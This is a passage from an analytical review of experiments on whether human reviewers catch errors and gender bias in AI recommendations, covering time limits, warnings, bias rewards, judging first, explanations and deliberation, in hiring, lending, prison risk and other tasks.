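Difficulty probably also contributed. Holm and colleagues counted a classification as correct if it matched the majority of the technologists working without suggestions on the traditional recording. Even before the researchers added errors, the suggestions matched that majority only about 76% of the time. So many of the wrong suggestions must have been for stretches where one trained person had already disagreed with most of the others, and people would probably have been slow on those anyway.

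This study does report how technologists responded to correct suggestions. On the traditional recording, they overrode about 9% of the correct suggestions and at least 82% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of at least 2.2. On the less familiar self-applied recording, d′ was at least 1.8. These figures somewhat overstate the technologists' performance, because their own votes defined the correct answers. The figures also don't show whether the pauses helped. Testing that would require comparing quick and slow responses to the same wrong suggestion.

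### Fairer lists at a Danish job portal

None of these studies concerns bias against a group. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined gender bias in recruiters' work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They analysed 58,765 vacancies that the recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could check or skip this list, and then searched a CV database for other people to contact.

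The measure of fairness is the share of available women who reach a given stage, divided by the share of available men who do. If recruiters contact 6% of the women and 8% of the men, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Among the candidates the AI ranked highest, the ratio averaged 0.70.

| Stage | Recruiter skipped the AI's list | Candidates from the AI's list | Candidates found after checking the list |
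|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed in the results | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Clicked for details | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The ratio rises from viewing to contacting in every column, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that more deliberation by humans results in fairer outcomes. But they inferred deliberation from the stage a candidate reached, without measuring it or the time recruiters spent. They assumed that recruiters look hardest at the people they contact, which is plausible on average. However, recruiters could also contact someone after seeing only the short summary in the search results, and they may have thought a great deal about a candidate they rejected.

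The rise could happen without any change in how recruiters treat women, because the ratios pool all the vacancies in a month. Suppose a recruiter views 150 CVs for an electrician job, 10% of them from women, and 50 CVs for a nursing job, 80% of them from women. She contacts 20 people for each job and keeps the proportion of women in each the same. Women make up 28% of the CVs she viewed (55 of 200) but 45% of the people she contacted (18 of 40), only because the electrician job accounts for three quarters of the CVs and half of the contacts.

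Something similar may have happened at Jobindex. Recruiters there aim to contact 15 to 25 people for each vacancy but have no target for how many they view. It is unknown whether they searched longest in fields with few women, but comparing the stages within each vacancy would show how much this matters.

The recruiters might also have corrected for flaws in the software's ranking. If it placed too many unsuitable men near the top, a recruiter who judged each CV on its merits would remove more men than women. Human review would then help even if she noticed no bias. This explanation is also more plausible than a deliberate effort to balance the list, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters could only guess at gender from the rest of the CV.

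Recruiters who checked the AI's list ended up with fairer lists overall than those who skipped it (0.85 compared with 0.81). But recruiters chose which lists to check, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. Even before review, the AI's highest-ranked candidates had a ratio of 0.71 where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. By this rough estimate, the choice of vacancies could account for most of the difference between the final lists.

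The study also can't show whether recruiters rejected good recommendations, because Jobindex doesn't find out who gets the job. The closest measure is whether the candidates recruiters contacted responded positively. Vacancies with fairer lists had very slightly higher rates of positive response (a correlation of 0.07), so there is no sign that fairness made the lists worse, though candidates who respond positively aren't necessarily suitable for the job.

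Jobindex's records may contain better evidence on the effect of time. The company tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that this could explain why the ratios vary from month to month, though they did not test it. Workload is a better guide to the effect of time than the stage a candidate reached, because a recruiter's agreement with the AI doesn't determine how busy she is. But busy months might also bring in different kinds of jobs.

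### Experiments that set the time

When researchers set the time for each case, a reviewer's disagreement can't lengthen the review. Shaw and Nave did this with their 30-second limit, which mainly made it harder for people to reach the right answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (*Deciding Fast and Slow*, 2020) varied the time in smaller steps and used advice that people could not avoid seeing.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to pull their own judgment towards it. On one account, people start from that answer and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. If so, more time should let them adjust further.

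In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. They then judged 36 more students while seeing an AI's prediction for each. These students came in four blocks of nine, and people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student depending on the block. The order of the blocks was random for each person, and nobody could move on early. In each block, Rastogi and colleagues reversed two of the AI's correct predictions.

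People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A straight line fitted to the results for all four time limits rises about 15 points over this range. But the experiment was small, and the true rise could plausibly be between about 2 and 27 points.

Rastogi and colleagues do not report how often people overrode right advice, but the rate can't have been more than about 13%. People disagreed with about 10% of the 28 predictions that weren't reversed, however much time they had, and the AI's overall accuracy implies that 21 of those 28 were right. The extra overrides were therefore mostly of reversed predictions. If people overrode 10% of right predictions throughout, their d′ for the reversed ones rose from about 1.2 to 1.7. This is good evidence that time can help people find errors, because neither disagreement nor hard cases can explain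 the rise.

But these errors were unusually easy to find. The AI's original prediction was right and based on the facts on the screen, so those facts contradicted the reversed prediction. The other seven wrong predictions were the AI's own mistakes, about students whose results didn't match what their records suggested. People rejected so few of the 28 predictions that they can't have caught more than about 40% of these seven, even if they never rejected a right prediction. Rereading the same ten facts for another 15 seconds would not help much if the facts were misleading.

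People who accepted the advice were probably not biased either, because following it was reasonable given what they knew, as it was with Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Rastogi and colleagues had told them that the AI was 85% accurate and had chosen practice cases in which it was. In the test, its accuracy fell to 58% because of the reversals and its own mistakes.

The paper's own model makes this clearer. It describes how a person combines the facts of a case, the AI's prediction and what they believed beforehand:

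odds of a pass = (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Someone who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1, and someone who is anchored to the AI has a β above 1. Suppose a person with no prior leaning thinks the facts favour a fail by three to one, while an AI that is 85% accurate predicts a pass. The AI's prediction is worth odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to one. Dividing by three leaves odds of 1.9 to one in favour of a pass, so even an unbiased person should follow the AI. If they knew the AI was only 58% accurate, its prediction would be worth 1.4 to one and they should reject it. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, but that rate depends on both β and how accurate people believe the AI to be.

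This objection affects the explanation but not the main finding that people with more time rejected more of the reversed predictions. The second experiment is a more serious problem for the idea that time alone helps.

This experiment had 479 participants and used the AI's own mistakes instead of reversed predictions. Rastogi and colleagues trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts, so that people would have information it lacked. They then tested a way of dividing limited time, giving people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. They assumed that extra time makes people more accurate when the AI is unsure, but less accurate when it is confident, because it leads them away from advice that is probably right.

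The table shows the results for the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, and for all cases together.

| Group | Time when the AI was unsure | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | Correct on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
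| AI, more time when it was unsure, with its confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

People who always got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure scored only about one point higher on the cases it got wrong than people who got 17.5 seconds. If extra time had helped as much as it did in the first experiment, the difference should have been seven or eight points. The group without AI also had 25 seconds per student and scored 24 points higher on these cases. The people with AI had the information and enough time to use it, so their errors came from seeing the wrong prediction.

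Showing the AI's confidence along with giving extra time raised accuracy on these cases to 43.8%. No group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra time helped. The AI was unsure and wrong on about a quarter of all cases, so the improvement should have raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points over the group that had the same timing but didn't see the confidence. Overall accuracy rose by 0.9 points, so people may have lost some of the benefit by overriding correct advice on other cases.

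When the AI was confident, the plan had the opposite effect to what Rastogi and colleagues expected. People given only 10 seconds for these cases agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the two groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Even when the AI was both confident and right, they overrode it 14% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect these people had come to distrust the AI because they got long reviews only on cases where it was unsure and often wrong.

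The same people spent more time on cases where they disagreed with the AI. An employer who looked only at decision times would have found more overrides among the slow decisions, as in the invented example, even though people overrode the AI more often under the shorter time limit.

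## Whether asking people to look for errors or judge first makes them catch bias

Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment gave people extra seconds but no new task. An employer could warn reviewers that the system makes errors, pay them to find its bias, or have them decide before they see its advice.

Any of these could also change decisions without improving anyone's judgment. A recruiter who hears that the software is unfair to women can add five points to every woman's score without reading a single application. Her shortlists will contain more women, but she won't know which scores were wrong.

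### Warning reviewers or making them responsible

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction in a hiring task. They started from the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people weigh information more carefully when they have a reason to. Their 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. They had up to ten minutes per job and a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

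Everyone read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. Half the participants saw one percentage score per applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

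People could see the errors only if they opened an applicant's profile. Each profile led to more detailed pages and then to a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about personality. Kupfer and colleagues measured systematic processing by how long people spent on each level, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. The table shows the clearest differences in checking and the results for decision quality.

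| Average per person | No extra text | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased checking on four of 18 measures. The responsibility notice increased none of them, although people who read it said they felt more responsible. Neither text significantly improved the choice of applicants.

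The extra checking may still have helped. People who opened more detailed pages for the first job tended to choose better applicants (a correlation of 0.49). If opening pages caused the better choices, the warned group's seven extra pages should have improved its average by about a quarter of an applicant. Its average was 0.29 higher, but with about 30 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

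For the second job, the warned group did their extra checking in the chatbot transcripts, but none of the planted errors were visible in them, and the group chose no better than the others. The warning had told people to check everything but not what kind of error to look for.

The task was a good test of judgment in one respect, because everyone had to choose exactly five applicants. People could not do better just by becoming more suspicious and rejecting more applicants. They had to find the right ones to swap. But every group already averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement.

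The warned group also rated its own performance higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 for the group with no extra text. The higher score partly reflects the extra checking, because two of the four questions behind it asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked. It therefore does not necessarily show misplaced confidence.

Kupfer and colleagues give two possible reasons why the responsibility notice failed. In earlier research, people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible only for its outcome. And people in a laboratory already expect someone to evaluate them, so the notice may have added little.

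The choice of dashboard mattered even less. People who saw a single score spent less time on the opening page (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job), but they checked the other pages just as much and chose equally suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, although their results show neither benefit.

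The planted errors were about qualifications, which a careful reader can check in a single file, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps people notice bias against a group.

A field experiment with loan officers is more encouraging. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that the officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. These were real lending decisions, and the gain in accuracy suggests that the officers did more than favour one group. But a general shift in their decisions could also have improved accuracy, such as approving more loans if the AI was too strict.

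### Paying people to find bias

Paying people to find bias can show them what to look for as well as motivate them to look. In *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Li and Fan also drew on the elaboration likelihood model. They ran two experiments with real-world data in which they paid people to identify and correct an algorithm's biased predictions. In the first, the reward reduced bias compared with a control condition without making the predictions less accurate.

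The abstract gives neither the size of the reduction nor the definition of bias. Both matter because people can reduce bias and keep accuracy steady without finding any biased predictions.

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. An AI approves 60 of the men but only 40 of the women. Of the 60 women it rejects, 30 would repay. Two reviewers, each paid to close the gap, separately approve 20 of the rejected women. One reads the files, and the other draws names from a hat. The table shows the results for women, with the hat results averaged over possible draws.

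| Who decides | Women approved | Approved women who would repay | Correct decisions about the 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Reviewer who draws names | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Reviewer who reads the files | 60 | 45 | 70 |

Both reviewers remove the gap in approval rates. The one who draws names is as likely to overturn a correct rejection as a mistaken one, so her d′ is zero, yet accuracy doesn't fall. If Li and Fan's participants behaved like her, a lender could get the same result by lowering the software's cut-off for women. A rise in accuracy for the group the algorithm had treated unfairly would be better evidence that people had found its mistakes.

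The second experiment compared a reward for correcting bias with a reward for accuracy. The bias reward reduced bias more, especially among people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. These people may work hard for either reward, but only the bias reward gives them a particular reason to compare how the algorithm treats different groups. People who dislike effortful thinking may not put in enough effort for the type of reward to matter.

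This result counts somewhat against the idea that people simply favoured one group across the board. Doing that takes little thought, so people low in need for cognition could have done it too. But first working out which group the algorithm disfavours may take thought, even if the correction afterwards is crude. To settle the question, researchers would have to count how many of the changed predictions were originally wrong.

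The reward also differs from the implicit association test that Wilson and colleagues gave before the hiring task, because the test directs people's attention to their own bias instead of the algorithm's.

Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which money significantly improved people's performance in settings without AI. But in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people used AI suggestions to extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports, and common performance incentives had no effect. In Shaw and Nave's study, people rewarded for accuracy rejected far more faulty answers, but they also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

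Participants in *Bias in the Loop* were also less likely to correct the AI when correcting it took extra effort. A bonus may therefore achieve little if overriding a score takes a recruiter more work than accepting it. Making overrides easier would be cheaper than raising the bonus, though recruiters might then override more scores carelessly.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. The system gives its rating first, and an official then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that officials agree with the system 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend.

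These two figures measure different things, so they are less damning together than they sound. The 18% applies only to high-risk ratings, while the agreement rate covers all ratings, many of which may be easy to agree with. Changing a rating also takes more work, because a second person has to approve the change. The officials probably don't know the 18% figure, since the system doesn't display it.

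Agudo and colleagues built a simplified version of this process to test whether people would do better if they made their own judgment first. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes. For each, they saw seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

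Half the participants judged each defendant as high, medium or low before they saw the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed that rating. The other half did the same two steps in reverse order. For the third case, the table shows how many participants gave the answer that the witness statements supported.

| Step | Own judgment first | AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
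| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The large difference in the first row is between people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and people who had, so it shows that the AI misled people. Whether judging first protects people depends on their answers after they see the rating, and that difference was only nine points. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from about seven points worse to 25 points better. Of the people who judged first, 66% began with the right answer, but only 43% gave it after seeing the wrong rating.

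Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating, while 67 settled on "medium". If we counted only agreement with the AI, those 67 would look like successful overrides, even though every witness statement either pointed clearly or leaned one way. The wrong advice seems to have made people doubt an answer more often than it made them adopt the opposite one.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong about three cases. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who hadn't. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 71 for those who had seen its rating and 80 for those who hadn't. Seeing the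 wrong ratings first shifted people's judgments toward the AI's by about ten points, even though Agudo and colleagues had deliberately made the cases easy.

Again, judging first did not protect people from the errors. When confirming or changing the ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Other experiments had results more favorable to asking people to judge first. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, asking people for a first answer was one of the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it.

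The final step may explain the difference. In those two experiments, people ended by deciding whether to change their own answer, while in the prison simulation they ended by deciding whether to confirm the AI's rating, so their first judgment no longer had any official standing. Agudo and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, but an employer could easily lose the benefit of a first judgment by making the AI's score the default again.

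None of the cases involved bias against a group. A first judgment could be useful against such bias even if it doesn't protect the person who makes it from the AI's influence. If recruiters record their choices before seeing the AI's, an employer can compare how many women or minority applicants they chose before and after. That could reveal the AI's influence across hundreds of files, even if no recruiter had noticed it in a single file. It would not show which choices were fairer, because the recruiters' first choices might also be biased.

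Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person make the decision, an AI give a second opinion, and a human auditor or committee examine any disagreement. The procedure in *Beyond AI advice* is similar, except that the person who settles the disagreement never sees the AI's answer.

### What a first judgment costs in time

A recruiter who judges first has to work through every file, including the ones the AI got right. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured this extra work with puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens by following rules on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting either of the last two as overreliance.

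The table gives results from their second experiment, in which 316 people had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could. People under time pressure saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a mark.

| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure, advice first | 76 | 41% | 0.77 |
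| No time pressure, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 0.79 |
| Time pressure, advice first | 41 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Time pressure, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 0.76 |

Without time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference. People with enough time probably worked through the puzzle even when the advice was already on the screen. Under time pressure, answering first reduced overreliance by 15 points, but it took a third longer and hardly changed the average score.

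At those speeds, a person who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 marks. A person who gave their own answer first would finish about 22 puzzles and earn about 17 marks. For a busy recruiter, judging first would therefore be worth the time only if accepting a bad recommendation did much more harm than leaving a file unread.

The small change in marks also suggests that some of the extra overrides were poor. If people had replaced every bad recommendation they newly rejected with the best medicine, their average mark should have risen by four to five points out of 100, but it rose by two. The shortfall could be due to chance, but people may also have swapped one poor answer for another or rejected some good advice.

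Asking only some people to answer first may reduce the burden. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI early in the session usually did so later too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the accuracy of the more reliant half from 55% to 70%, while the less reliant half did about as well either way. Scores on a need-for-cognition questionnaire did not significantly predict who would overrely, so an employer would probably learn more from how people handled earlier cases.

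### When the first judgment is only a guess

People have little reason to defend a first judgment if they know almost nothing about the question. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking an AI's answers on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and everyone guessed before seeing the AI's. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance.

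In one of two studies, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they guessed first and then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final answer. Half of the freelancers also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its work.

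That is about 16 hours of research per person. At the end, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every answer unread. Ten other people who did the research without any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others were among the lowest scorers.

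The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The effect was weaker for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped people somewhat to tell them apart. The same pattern appeared among the 39 freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who finds that one claim in the AI's answer is true may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the error lies elsewhere. This would explain why making more effort after seeing advice can worsen overreliance.

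Lack of knowledge could also explain it. The AI may have been wrong on questions where the information a layperson can find online is misleading. To separate the two explanations, researchers could take just those questions and compare people who had seen the AI's answer with people who hadn't, but they would need far more than ten people in the second group.

In the other study, half of the 192 participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which was meant to counter confirmation bias. Everyone then questioned the AI freely before deciding. The AI's own first answer was again right 75% of the time. People who had read both arguments ended up right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

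When the AI's first answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, though this was an exploratory result. Overall, they also moved less towards the AI's answer. The odds they gave it rose about threefold during the task, compared with fivefold for the others. Recchia and colleagues did not find that this caution was significantly stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, so the arguments may have made people more reluctant to believe the AI without making them better at judging it.

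Some people did find errors. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI's first answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer later in the conversation, so the person could have succeeded by believing the AI.

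## Whether explanations and discussion help reviewers contradict the right recommendations

In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people could question the AI freely before deciding, but they did no better than someone who accepted every answer. Explanations sometimes make an AI easier to oversee, as designers often hope. If a recruiter reads that an applicant scored 87 because of her law degree, and the file shows no law degree, the recruiter knows the score is wrong. But if the AI overestimated how much a law degree matters for the job, the explanation accurately describes where the score came from, and reading it carefully may only make the score seem more justified.

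Explanations could therefore help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones, make them more or less willing to override any recommendation, or only add reading time. Buçinca and colleagues' study can't show which of these happens, because it compared cognitive forcing designs with advice that already came with explanations.

### Advice split by type of data

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts set the right answers, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that the advice was right on 75% of them. Participants had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on.

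One group saw only the AI's overall advice. A second also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. A third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three assessments, each with its own explanation. The table shows the results, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

| Display | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | d′ | c |
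|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With separate assessments | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". It was five points higher with the richest display than with the simplest, although people caught fewer of the AI's errors with the richest display.

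People with the richest display made more correct decisions than people with the simplest one, even though they overrode fewer wrong recommendations, because right recommendations were three times as common as wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, people with the simplest display accepted about 51 of the 75 right ones and overrode 11 of the 25 wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. People with the richest display accepted 58 and overrode nine, making 67. Trusting the AI more gained them seven correct decisions and lost them two. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 75 correct decisions.

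The improvement therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the richest display would have raised the share of correct decisions only from 55.8% to 56.4%. With an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the display would have made decisions worse.

The richest display also had the highest d′, but the difference is small, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that either addition affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. The threshold changed much more than d′. The fall in overrides of wrong advice is less certain than the rise in acceptance of right advice, because the differences among the four groups could be due to chance. But when the researchers pooled the groups with and without explanations, the separate assessments significantly reduced overrides of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

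This happened because people took agreement between the AI's two separate assessments as confirmation that its advice was right. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

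Both assessments came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. Still, it was understandable that people found agreement reassuring, because two sources that agree are often more likely to be right, and people got no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. They also received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to look harder at the car.

### Explanations of biased advice

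An explanation could help more with bias if it shows that the AI used information it should have ignored. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision Making*. As Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and people then read the biographies and decided whether to override the predictions. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

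People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made after seeing job-related words. According to De-Arteaga, the explanations led to neither better nor fairer decisions.

The highlighted words show how the AI reached its prediction, not whether the prediction is right. In an invented example, the AI labels ten women as teachers and highlights "she" each time, and seven of them are teachers. A reviewer who objects to the reasoning and overrides all ten predictions corrects three mistakes and makes seven new ones. Her objection to the system is sound, but she would have to read the rest of each biography to find out which labels are wrong.

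Highlighted words that look relevant can have the opposite effect and hide bias. An AI could treat men and women differently without using "he" or "she", for example by giving too much weight to job-related words that are more common in women's biographies. A reviewer who checks only whether the highlighted words are about the job would miss this.

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) studied explanations that never mentioned gender. Their 294 participants acted as hiring managers, and each made 60 choices between two candidates. They made the first 20 alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations and the last 20 alone. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

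While the AI was giving advice, 14 of the 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman. In these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the outcome. For example, it might explain that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

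When the candidates had similar qualifications, people followed the AI 70% of the time. The AI chose the same gender in all 14 mixed-gender pairs, which an unbiased AI would do only about once in 8,000 attempts, so anyone keeping count had strong evidence of bias. Only eight of the 294 participants reported it. Others may have noticed without saying so, because the only prompt was an optional, open question about whether they had noticed anything about the tool.

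The explanations did little to help people find the pattern. Kuhl and Bush had paired the candidates so that the one the AI recommended was better on at least one score, which meant the explanation could always include a legitimate reason for the choice. A recruiter who checked that reason against the file would find that it was true.

The explanations did affect what people chose later. In the last 20 choices, people who had seen only recommendations leaned towards the gender the AI had favoured, while people who had also seen explanations leaned the other way. If most of them hadn't noticed the AI's bias, most can't have been deliberately compensating for it. Perhaps repeated reminders of what the rejected candidates lacked made people think more about those candidates.

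A manager who starts favouring women because of an AI that favoured men isn't showing good judgment either, because they now have a different threshold for each group, as the AI did. Choosing the candidate with the higher total score more often would be a better sign that the explanations had helped. Kuhl and Bush's pairs could be used to test this, because the candidates' totals matched only on average and probably differed by at least five points in roughly a third of pairs.

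### Reasoning that crowds out what the reviewer knows

Explanations might be more useful to reviewers who have information that the AI lacks, because they could see where that information would have mattered and correct the recommendation. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 applicants.

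For the first 20 applicants, people and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, people also saw a rating of personality fit, as if they had met the applicant, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Fit mattered most in the formula that produced the right answers. Each extra point multiplied the odds of being hired by about 4.5 for fit, 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

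Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final prediction. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Others saw a short or long version of its reasoning, the step-by-step working that a language model produces before it answers.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person also knew the fit rating | Gain in accuracy when people had the fit rating |
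|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When people had important information that the AI lacked, those who saw its reasoning agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who didn't. They had made their own judgments before seeing the AI's, had the relevant knowledge and knew what the AI was missing, so the usual remedies for too little thought and too little knowledge were in place. The long reasoning was no more persuasive than the short version.

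All three groups agreed with the AI less and became much more accurate once they had the fit rating. Those who saw the reasoning missed two or three points of an 18-point gain, so "crowds out" overstates the loss.

Some of that difference may not be a loss. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 applicants, when relying on the AI was sensible, which left that group less room to improve. The agreement rates don't show how often each group accepted right and wrong recommendations among the last 20 applicants, which we would need to know to tell whether sensitivity fell.

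### Arguing with the AI

None of these explanations let the reviewer respond, for example by telling the AI that it has given too much weight to grades or asking why it ignored a reference. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that people could argue with and tested it on graduate admissions. Their 153 participants, all of whom had once been admitted to an American graduate programme, judged four applicants' chances of admission.

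One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and how much each fact about the applicant contributed to it, and then decided. A third group also gave their own views first, but had to say how much each fact should count. They then saw the AI's figures beside their own and could discuss any of them in a chat.

The AI could also change its mind. It combined its opinion on a fact with the person's, using its own uncertainty (U) and the strength of the person's argument (S), both of which the system estimated:

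new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − U + S)

For example, if U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the AI moves halfway towards the person's position. It moves further when it is less certain or the argument is stronger.

People took a median of 236 seconds per decision with the discussion, 33 with ordinary explanations and 23 alone. At those speeds, a recruiter with 200 files would need 13 hours with discussion and less than two with ordinary explanations.

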